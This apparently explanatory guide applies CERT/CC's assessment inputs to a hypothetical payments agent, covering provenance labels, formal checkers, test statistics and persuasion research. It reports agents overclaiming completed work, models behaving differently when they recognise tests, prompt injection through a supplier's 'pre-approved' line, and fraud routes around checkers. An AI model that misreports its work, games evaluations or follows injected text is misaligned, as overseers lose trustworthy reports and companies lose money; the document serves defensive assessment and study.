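A company can also limit what an influence is able to do, even if it can't measure the effect. Provenance labels record where each piece of data came from. For the payments agent, they could work like this:

1. Software marks the company's instructions as trusted, the order database as internal and everything from suppliers as untrusted.
2. When a step combines several pieces of data, the result gets the least trusted of their labels. A summary of a supplier's email stays untrusted even though the company's own agent wrote it.
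3. Before any payment, ordinary program code checks the labels. It accepts an untrusted amount only if the amount equals the one on the order. Untrusted text can never change a bank account or count as an approval.

These rules would have stopped all 46 wrong payments in the test with the "pre-approved" line, because none of the amounts matched the order. The line might still have influenced the agent, but it could not have acted on it. If the software saves the labels with the agent's notes, the note from March will still be labelled untrusted in June.

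The main drawback is that untrusted labels spread. Once a model has read a supplier's email, everything it writes in that run depends on untrusted data. The company could have a separate model extract only the invoice number and the amount, so that the model in charge of payments never sees the rest of the email. But then the payment model couldn't read a supplier's explanation that only 60 percent of the goods have arrived. A clerk would have to handle such cases, which would take an hour a day if there were 12 invoices and each needed five minutes. Developers would also have to adapt every tool to preserve the labels, because if a single tool drops them, the data that passes through it can no longer be traced.

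Labels record where data came from but not whether it is true. The order database might contain an account number that a clerk copied from a fraudulent email, and the software would treat it as internal. Labels also don't track the influence of the order of options or of a model's training. An untrusted label on a payment shows only that a supplier's text could have affected it, so the company would still need counterfactual tests to find out whether it did.

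### Exposure is not the same as traceability

None of the four inputs directly measures the hidden influences in CERT/CC's definition of Opaque. An assessor could therefore give the same four levels to two companies' identical payments agents, even if one company used labels and regularly tested every route and the other did neither.

A separate decision point, CERT/CC's *AIVSS Environment and Adaptation*, partly fills this gap. An agent is Isolated if changes in its surroundings don't affect it unless a person updates its inputs, Connected if such changes can affect it within "controlled, auditable bounds", and Pervasive if they can substantially redirect what it does. The level depends on what the agent remembers, which outside signals it reacts to, whether it can take on other identities, and how it works with other agents.

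The payments agent reacts to whatever suppliers write, has one fixed identity and works alone. If it keeps nothing between runs, it is Connected in CERT/CC's table. If it could save notes between runs, it would be Pervasive, unless the company also restricted it to a narrow set of vetted data. The higher grade fits the problem with the supplier's note from March, which affected a payment three months later.

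An assessor can rate an agent Connected without checking whether anybody can trace the influences on it, although the word "auditable" suggests that somebody can. The payments agent would be Connected even if the company kept no traces. An agent's exposure to its surroundings therefore affects its rating in CERT/CC's table for the Agentic Impact Level, but the difficulty of tracing the effects of those surroundings can go unrecorded.

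The company could close the gap by adding to its own definition of Transparent a requirement to record the source of every input and test the main routes of influence. The payments agent would stay Fragmented, but the assessor should still write next to that level that an unverified "pre-approved" line raised the share of wrong payments from 12 to 23 percent.

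## What can be verified about an agent

The payments agent must not pay more than 5,000 euros without approval. Even if it has kept to this limit in every test, the company would like better evidence before trusting it with a bank account. CERT/CC's third input, Verification Capability, measures whether such evidence is available.

CERT/CC defines the levels by invariants, which are properties that must hold in every run. An agent is Provable if people can verify its critical safety or correctness invariants, and Key Invariants Verifiable if they can verify some critical properties but not all. It is Unverifiable if they can't prove correctness or invariants in practice. Because practical checks count, an agent could be Provable without a mathematical proof. CERT/CC doesn't specify how strong the practical evidence must be or which properties are critical.

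### Models, programs, outputs and limits

An assessor first has to decide what to verify, because the answer can differ for each part of the same agent:

| Part | Claim about the payments agent | Can anybody verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It always chooses the right order | No, only test it |
| The program around the model | It turns "1.840,00" into 1,840 | Usually, as with ordinary software |
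| A single output | This payment equals the amount on order 4417 | Yes, by looking at the order |
| The limits on its actions | No unapproved payment exceeds 5,000 euros | Yes, if something outside the model enforces the limit |

Checking a single output requires something to compare it with. The company can compare a payment with an order, but if the agent writes that a supplier has confirmed its new account by phone, there may be no record to check.

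### A checker for the payments agent

Suppose the company takes the bank login away from the agent and gives it to a small program, the checker. The agent can now only propose payments, and the checker handles each proposal like this:

1. It reads the amount, the currency and the payee. If anything is missing or malformed, it refuses.
2. If the amount is 5,000 euros or less, it sends the payment to the bank.
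3. If the amount is higher, it looks for an unused approval of exactly this amount and payee. If it finds one, it marks the approval as used and sends the payment.
4. Otherwise it refuses.

The checker sends payments only in steps 2 and 3. In step 2 the amount is at most 5,000 euros, and in step 3 there is an approval, so the checker never sends an unapproved payment above the limit. This proof doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds if the provider replaces the model or a doctored invoice hijacks it. For the same reason, it is no evidence that the agent proposes sensible payments.

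With dozens of rules, people make mistakes in such proofs, so researchers let a computer check them. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote a checker in Lean, a programming language that can also express proofs and verify them. It allows an action under this condition:

allow ⇔ (some permit applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no rule produced an error)

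The last part matters when information is missing. Suppose a rule allows payments to accounts that are not on a fraud list, and the list is offline. A poorly written checker might find no match and allow the payment, but this one blocks the payment. The researchers separately defined the rules' meaning in mathematical logic and proved that the checker's decisions always agree with that definition.

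The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that the agent has no other route to the same result. If the payments agent can also open the bank's website in a browser, the proof is still correct but no longer protects the company. The assessor should look for every login that can be used to move money, and for payments on the bank statement that the checker never recorded.

The other assumption is that the checker's information is true. If the checker reads an amount of 4,900 as euros and the bank pays it in pounds, the payment exceeds the limit. The approvals must be genuine too. In the assessor's sample, two of the three large payments had approvals from a login that four clerks share, and the checker would have accepted both.

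### Harm within the rules

Suppose a fraudster gets a fake supplier onto the company's books and sends 40 invoices for 4,900 euros each. The agent pays them all, and the company loses 196,000 euros even though the agent never broke the rule.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a checker that allowed payments only to people the user had named or previously paid. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the money the attacker had asked for to someone the user had previously paid, which the checker allowed.

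The company could require approval once a supplier's unapproved payments reach 10,000 euros in a month. A checker needs a history of payments to enforce this. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) reports that Cedar, a policy language released by Amazon Web Services, keeps no such history between decisions. Other software would therefore have to supply the running total. LeanGuard's rules can refer to earlier events. It also records an action before carrying it out, so an agent that gets no reply from the bank can't simply pay again.

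Rules that use an agent's history create new targets for attackers. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that multi-step policies can depend on parts of the trace that an attacker can write. If the checker adds up payments by the supplier's name on the invoice, a fraudster can split payments across 40 names. Adding up payments by bank account would be safer, though a fraudster with several accounts could still get around the check.

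### How many requirements can become rules

A company can verify a requirement only if it is stated precisely. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 sets of safety and security tests for agents and found that 85 percent stated no verifiable requirement. Some instructed the agent to refuse anything "unsafe" but didn't define the word.

The researchers then took three more precise policies and judged which requirements ordinary program code could enforce:

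| Policy | Enforceable requirements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 60% |
| All three | 93 of 126 | 74% |

Simple checks were enough for 95 percent of the enforceable requirements. For example, a program can compare the owner of a ticket with the customer who wants to cancel it. The remaining requirements concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense, such as what counts as an explicit request.

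The 74 percent figure probably wouldn't apply to an ordinary company's policy. The researchers chose policies that were already precise, and language models wrote most of the medical one. But they consider the figure a lower bound because they may have missed some methods. A company can also make a vague requirement enforceable by narrowing it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but that would also block it for a customer who asks for "my money back".

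Somebody also has to translate the written policy into rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) identifies this as a weak point, because existing systems often leave the translation to a language model and don't validate the result. Yu and colleagues' software had to repair or reject 37 percent of the rules a model drafted for an airline and 13 percent of those for a shop. One draft required customers to identify themselves before the agent did anything, which blocked the two lookups the agent needed to identify them.

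Software can find many such faults before anyone uses the rules. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system that searches for cases where the drafted rules would violate a fixed invariant, and puts the rules into use only if there are none. But this can't show that the company chose the right invariant. As *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out, rules that always give the same answer are not necessarily correct or complete.

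### What enforcement achieves and costs

Two of these systems have published results with and without the checker:

| Test | Result | Without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, airline | Changes to records that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| NOMOS, shop | Changes to records that broke the policy | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| NOMOS, bank | Successful attacks | 46.5% | 0% |
| NOMOS, bank | Ordinary tasks completed | 79.2% | 70.8% |
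| LeanGuard, customer service | Tasks completed | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, seven applications | Successful direct attacks | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| LeanGuard, seven applications | Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The airline figure is 66.3 percent on a strict reading of when the agent needed the customer's confirmation, and 36.8 percent on a looser one. In LeanGuard's customer-service test, agents without the checker made at least 33 changes that its rules forbid, and agents with it made none. That result follows almost directly from the design, so a buyer can learn more from how many fewer tasks agents complete with the checker.

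Task completion fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent because Sankar and colleagues had given the agents permission only to read data in that test, so tasks that required changes failed. In telecoms, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, completion stayed at about 75 percent while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent. The company would face a similar trade-off with the payments agent, since a checker that refused every payment would stop the harmful ones but also block the legitimate ones.

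Mondl and colleagues, who work for a company that sells agent security, used a language model to translate the medical policy into Cedar. The resulting rules covered more of the policy than earlier hand-written ones, which by the researchers' count covered 23 of its 88 requirements. But when applied to recordings of ordinary tasks, the new rules blocked all 89 runs in which an agent with unrestricted tools had tried to change a record. A live agent might have adapted, for example by asking for confirmation, but the recordings can't show this.

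Some systems also produce proofs while handling an agent's requests. When LeanGuard refuses an action, a separate search can look for a similar action that the policy allows and return it with a proof that it is allowed. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent wants to spend 70, the search could propose 40, if the task allows a smaller amount. The search found a provably allowed alternative for 88 of 252 refusals caused by wrong values, typically in 2 milliseconds. It was tested on recorded refusals, so no agent has yet received such a correction while working.

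Checkers of this kind can't stop harm done by words alone. Attacks that worked through the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2 percent of customer-service and travel runs with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0 percent without it. The payments agent could also send a false message to the finance staff without proposing any payment.

Most of this evidence comes from simulated customers and accounts. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed four areas: power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. They found that developers in all four had made only limited use of formal verification and monitoring during operation.

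### Rice's theorem

No tool can decide from an agent's code, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break a given rule. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program eventually stops. Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to all properties of what programs compute, except trivial ones that all programs or no programs have.

No tool can decide, for every program, whether it will ever pay more than 5,000 euros. Suppose such a tool existed. Take a program that makes no payments and add a line at the end that pays 6,000 euros. The new program breaks the limit if the original program stops, and otherwise it never reaches the last line. The tool could therefore decide whether any program that makes no payments stops, which is impossible.

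Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but people can still prove things about a particular program, such as the checker, which has four steps and always finishes. Designers of policy languages often leave out loops so that software can analyse every policy in the language. The checker's task is also easier than that of the procedure Rice's theorem rules out, because it only compares each proposed payment with the rules and doesn't have to predict what the agent will do.

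The number of possible inputs is a bigger obstacle to verifying the model than the theorem is. A language model that accepts inputs up to a fixed length is a finite system, so in theory somebody could try every input. But if there are 100,000 possible tokens, an email of only 100 tokens has 10^500 possible versions, and nobody has formally defined the right response to most of them.

### What a test without failures can establish

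The company can only test properties that no checker can enforce, such as choosing the right order when two match. Suppose the agent handles n invoices without a failure, and the runs are independent. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

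| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | about 1,390 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 1 |

For larger tests, the bound is close to 3 divided by n. An agent that passes all 300 runs may fail far less than 1 percent of the time, because the bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. But an agent that fails on 1 percent of payments would pass the same 300-run test about 5 percent of the time.

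The bound is too optimistic if the runs are not independent. Suppose the assessor reaches 300 runs by giving the agent ten invoices 30 times each. If the agent always gets a given invoice right or always gets it wrong, the repeats add no information. The assessor has tested only ten invoices, and the upper bound on the share that the agent gets wrong is 26 percent. Repeats help measure how much the agent varies, but calculating this bound requires many different invoices, chosen at random from those the agent will handle.

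The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. After a model update, the company has to start counting from zero. If it can't find out whether the provider has changed the model, the assessor should record the model's status as "not externally verifiable". *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) uses this finding for private settings. A test on 300 honest invoices provides no bound for doctored ones, because an attacker doesn't choose invoices at random.

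### When a model recognises a test

Test results are also less informative if the agent behaves differently during tests. This might happen because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Invented company names or contradictory replies from a simulated bank might reveal the test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The study measured whether models can recognise tests when asked, not how often they consider unprompted whether they are being tested.

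Researchers often estimate the unprompted rate by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but models don't always write such thoughts down. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute:

| Model | Recognised tests when asked afterwards | Mentioned being tested unprompted |
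|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the newer model was less aware. Donnelly and colleagues also trained a model to print a "§" sign in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried to predict whether the sign would appear from the model's internal numbers, using the Jacobian lens and other methods, but none worked reliably.

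Anthropic has nevertheless used such methods on its own models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company reported signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43 percent of the transcripts from one audit. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35 percent. In the post, cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe.

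The effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a test of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent of runs, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a single task, and peralice calls it tentative.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study in which six models obeyed warnings less often in test cases than in roughly comparable real ones, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of the test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real ones. When they guessed correctly that the test was about obeying warnings, they succeeded in 61.3 percent of attempts. That fell to 22.8 percent when they thought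 it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for an attack.

Anthropic reported that awareness of tests and grading seemed to have only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8. An assessor can't assume that the effects will be modest in another model, or know in advance which way they will bias its results.

If the payments agent recognises 180 of the 300 test runs as tests and is especially careful in those, only the other 120 resemble real use, so the upper bound rises from 1 to about 2.5 percent. If it recognises every run, the test provides no bound for real use. The assessor usually doesn't know how many runs the agent recognised.

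Real invoices and exact copies of the company's systems make a test harder to recognise. The company can also have the agent propose payments for real invoices while clerks continue to make the payments, and compare the agent's proposals with what the clerks paid. The proof about the checker doesn't have this problem, because the checker refuses an unapproved payment of 7,200 euros whether or not the model treats the situation as a test.

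### A level for the payments agent

The level depends on which properties the company considers critical, so it should write the list before the assessment. Suppose it chooses these:

| Critical property | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| No unapproved payment exceeds 5,000 euros | Proof about the checker, and a search for other routes |
| No invoice number is paid twice | A further rule that uses the checker's history |
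| Money goes only to accounts in the supplier file | A further rule that compares account numbers |
| The agent chooses the right order when two match | Tests |
| Its messages to staff and suppliers are true | Spot checks, where records exist |

The payments agent's level is Key Invariants Verifiable. The company could raise the level to Provable by removing the last two properties from the list, but this would not make the agent safer. If the assessor found that the agent could also pay through the bank's website, nobody could rely on the checker's rules, and the level would drop to Unverifiable until the company closed that route.

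## Whether an agent can mislead the people who check it

Suppose the payments agent asks a clerk to approve a payment of 7,200 euros into a supplier's new bank account. Its note reads, "The supplier confirmed the new account by phone on Monday." The clerk knows the supplier and approves the payment without opening the trace, which contains no sign of a phone call.

Cases like this are a good reason to consider an agent's ability to mislead when assessing its predictability. Even if the company keeps complete logs and its checker refuses every large payment without an approval, the clerk may approve a payment that the logs wouldn't support if she relies on the agent's own account of it.

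CERT/CC's fourth input, Deceptiveness Potential, has three levels. An agent is Plain if its output is structured and has no persona, and Fluent if it writes natural language that is "not convincingly human". It is Persuasive if it can imitate a persona, produce deepfakes or carry out social engineering (manipulating people into giving away money or access). The definition in *Deceptiveness Potential* mentions only vulnerability reports, but an assessor has to apply the levels to everything the payments agent writes.

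The levels also leave a gap. Many current models can write an email that passes for a person's without imitating anyone in particular. Such an email is too humanlike for Fluent but doesn't clearly fit Persuasive.

### Error, skill, tendency and opportunity

The level combines four things that an assessor should examine separately, because each needs a different test:

| | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
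| Fluent error | The agent misreads "1.840,00", pays 1.84 euros and writes, "Your invoice is now paid in full" | Compare its messages with the records |
| Persuasive skill | A clerk objects to a payment, and the agent gives her ten plausible reasons until she approves it | Measure how often it changes people's minds |
| Tendency to deceive | The agent can't open an attachment but reports that it has checked it | Give it tasks that it can't finish |
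| Opportunity | The clerk sees only the agent's note before she approves | List the decisions that rest on its account alone |

An agent can make a fluent but false report without intending to mislead. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a program's default limit for search results from 100 to 20,000. The agent told the user to search again to see all the serious security findings, but the search page still requested only 100 results, so the change had no effect there. Overstatements of success made up 69.3 percent of the unfaithful claims in the study.

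*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents for a tendency to deceive. It disabled the tools an agent needed to read a file, or made a download fail, and checked whether the agent admitted the problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) instead used tasks that the agents could finish. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release, and compared the agents' reports with records of what they had read.

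In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file, even though a file counted as read if the agent read a single line unique to it. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5 percent it didn't mention the skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

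Smyth and colleagues deliberately draw no conclusion about intent. They cite research suggesting that training can reward a model for appearing to succeed, which could produce false reports without any plan to deceive. Whether or not the agent intends to deceive, the company shouldn't accept "I have checked all the attachments" as evidence.

Agents also give misleading reports outside tests. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) examined failures that users reported and found that 10.3 percent involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. The figure can't include cases that users never noticed.

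An agent's opportunity to mislead the people who check it depends mainly on the company's procedures. If the clerk must compare the new account with one a colleague has verified, a false note about a phone call will do little harm.

### How persuasive language models are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

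| Human persuaders | Points gained over the control group | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

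People were poor judges of whether their conversation partner's claims were true. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's impression that their partner had lied or made things up.

In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. The effects on opinion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the following five to ten months. That fading would do little to protect the company, because a clerk needs to stay convinced only until she approves the payment.

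An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes a model persuasive. It involved 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But the same instruction could make it less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78 percent with other instructions.

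Telling a model to invent information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. The false claims may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people change their minds. The finance staff can't take a long, detailed justification from the agent as a sign that a payment is right.

These experiments show what models can do when researchers tell them to persuade. They mostly concern political opinions, which people can't check against a record. A clerk who reads the order in front of her is in a better position to judge what an agent tells her about it.

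### Whether reviewers notice wrong answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 science, logic and probability questions that had correct answers, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

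When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right AI persuaded them 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent. Without this feedback, the right AI persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent, and the researchers found no advantage for the AI with the better record.

Even feedback gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 percent of people on a final question they were unsure about, compared with about 40 percent who would have switched by chance. They recognised that the AI was often wrong but couldn't tell why. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated honest error at 5.7 as an explanation and deliberate instructions to mislead at 5.9.

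Feedback in a finance department is slow. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the one who was owed the money may not complain until a month later, and a fraudster who receives a payment won't report it.

An explanation might seem to help, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people eight difficult exam problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation:

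| Shown with the answer | Answers people accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 58.5% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 64.5% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this. People accepted more answers than when they saw no explanation, but a smaller share of the answers they accepted was wrong. With about 200 judgements per group, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Presenting arguments both for and against an answer looks promising because it improved people's judgements without making them accept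 more answers.

Better results can also hide a failure to spot errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75 percent of cases. More detailed advice with explanations raised the share of cases that people handled correctly from 61.8 to 66.9 percent. The share rose because people followed the AI more often, and they did not get better at telling good advice from bad. Across all versions of the advice, they rejected about 39 percent of the wrong advice and 28 percent of the right advice. Someone who followed every suggestion would have been correct in 75 percent of cases without catching any errors.

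Doubtful cases are especially hard to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped when its first choice was right but did not help significantly when it was wrong. People adopted the wrong answers more often than not. The company could have the same problem if it sent a clerk only the difficult invoices, each with the agent's preferred answer attached.

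In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers used an AI assistant to check court cases against a list of requirements. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, and its correct advice helped more than its mistakes hurt. The reviewers may have caught these mistakes because each requirement posed a narrow question, which is easier to check than a general recommendation.

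*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, and that contradictions in an explanation could serve as a warning. According to research reviewed in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. For the payments agent, a link to the order would probably be more useful than another paragraph of reasons.

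The company can test this with its own clerks. Suppose the assessor gives them 60 proposed payments, 20 of which contain planted errors, along with the agent's notes. The clerks approve 12 of the 20 wrong payments. When they check a similar set with the records displayed beside the notes, they approve only 4. The assessor also has to count how many of the 40 correct payments they approve. If they approve 38 both times, the records are helping them find errors. If they approve only 20 with the records displayed, they may be refusing more payments whether or not they contain errors.

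### If nearly every agent can persuade

One objection to Deceptiveness Potential is that nearly every current language model has the capacity it measures. Even small models can be persuasive. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to choose the most persuasive of several replies from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, which was at least as large as the effect of a version of GPT-4o. If assessors rate almost every agent Persuasive, the level won't help a company choose between them.

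Measuring how often agents mislead the people who check them would distinguish between agents better than measuring whether they can. In the incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna.

One reply to the objection is that an assessor should rate the output that reaches people, which a company can restrict. The payments agent could send staff a fixed template with an invoice number, an order number, an amount, an account and one of three statuses: paid, held or needs approval. The model might still be able to write a moving appeal, but the template would have no field for it.

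The evidence suggests this would make the agent less persuasive. In the 2025 study, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, depending on the model. Jones and colleagues also found conversations much more persuasive than a single line giving the AI's answer. A word limit alone would reduce persuasiveness less, since the AI that wrote only about 50 words at a time still matched the coached debaters.

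A completed template can still contain false statements. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people saw an AI's label for a tutoring decision without any explanation. When the label was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision 66 percent of the time and online workers 75.5 percent. People who saw no AI suggestion did better. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people resisted a one-line hint no better when it was false than when it was true.

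Short messages can also leave out what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. A request to run a short command may look routine, but the command can start a script that does almost anything. "Approve payment of 7,200 euros?" would be just as unhelpful, because it doesn't mention the new account.

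The template's reliability therefore depends largely on what fills it in. If the model can write "yes" beside "account confirmed", the form only makes an unsupported claim look official. But if ordinary program code copies the amount and account from the payment instruction and shows the supplier file's account beside them, the agent can't misstate any of these. It could still choose the wrong order, or ignore an invoice so that nobody receives a message about it.

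Templates also make the agent less useful. It couldn't discuss a partial delivery with a supplier, so a clerk would have to write those emails. Adding a free-text field called "reason" would solve this but would also let the agent write persuasive arguments again.

### A level for the payments agent

The company could define the levels by what people receive from the agent:

- Plain: people see only fixed templates, and ordinary code fills in every value from the records.
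- Fluent: the agent writes free text with an automatic notice that software wrote it, and can't argue with the people who approve its payments.
- Persuasive: the agent can discuss a payment with the person who approves it, or present itself as a human.

Suppose the company's mail software adds such a notice to every message, and the agent can send notes to clerks but can't answer their objections. The agent would then be rated Fluent. An assessor who rated the underlying model's capacity would probably choose Persuasive, so the assessment should state whether it rates the model or the agent as deployed. The notice prevents the agent from posing as a person, but it may not make the text less convincing. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reduce their effect.

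The assessor should also record the agent's tendency to mislead. Suppose the assessor disables the tool for reading attachments and gives the agent 50 invoices. In 41 runs the agent reports the problem, and in 9 it falsely claims to have checked the attachment. The clerks need to know about those false claims, which the label "Fluent" doesn't show.

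## Combining the findings into a grade

The assessor now has a level for each of the four inputs. The payments agent is Bounded, Fragmented, Key Invariants Verifiable and Fluent.

### The rule behind the table

Four inputs with three levels each have 81 possible combinations. CERT/CC lists all of them in a decision table and gives each a grade. Five are Verifiable, 43 are Uncertain and 33 are Opaque. The draft doesn't explain the choice of grades, but all 81 fit a simple rule:

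- An agent is Opaque if two or more inputs are at their worst level.
- An agent is Verifiable if no input is at its worst level and at most one is at its middle level.
- Every other agent is Uncertain.

| Inputs at their worst level | Combinations | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 5 Verifiable, 11 Uncertain |
| One | 32 | All Uncertain |
| Two | 24 | All Opaque |
| Three | 8 | All Opaque |
| Four | 1 | Opaque |

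The rule is an inference from the table and doesn't appear in it. A later version could change a single row and break the rule, so an assessor should always look up the row. The rows run from 0 to 80. If the best level of each input counts as 0, the middle as 1 and the worst as 2, then

row = 27 × Non-Determinism + 9 × Opacity and Reflexivity + 3 × Verification Capability + Deceptiveness Potential

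The payments agent is at the middle level on every input, so its row is 27 + 9 + 3 + 1 = 40 and its grade is Uncertain.

"Opaque" is both a grade and the worst level of the Opacity and Reflexivity input. An agent at that level can still receive the grade Uncertain, or even be one step away from Verifiable if its other three inputs are at their best levels.

### Consequences of the rule

An agent rated Persuasive for Deceptiveness Potential cannot be Verifiable, and one rated Fluent can be Verifiable only if it is also Deterministic, Transparent and Provable. The grade therefore depends heavily on how the assessor interprets Deceptiveness Potential. An assessor who rates the underlying model instead of the deployed agent will probably call nearly every current agent Persuasive. None of those agents could be Verifiable, and any of them would be Opaque if one other input were also at its worst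 level.

The rule also gives all four inputs equal weight, and the draft doesn't explain why. Erratic behaviour and persuasive writing each put one input at its worst level, so they count the same, but the finance director may well care more about erratic payments than about persuasive emails.

Some agents don't fit the description of their grade. An Opaque agent is supposed to be erratic and hard to trace or verify, but the agent in row 20 is graded Opaque even though it is Deterministic and Provable, with a hidden process and persuasive output. It is hard to trace, but it isn't erratic or hard to verify. Seven of the 33 Opaque rows are for Deterministic agents, and seven are for Transparent ones. Someone who sees only the grade could wrongly conclude that such an agent is erratic or badly logged.

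A company that disagrees with the grade in a row may change it. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* lets each organisation set the outcomes in a table, since they express how much risk it accepts, and asks it to document its choices and apply them consistently. The guidance advises against changing the inputs or the definitions of their levels, because teams can compare their decisions only if they use the same inputs and definitions.

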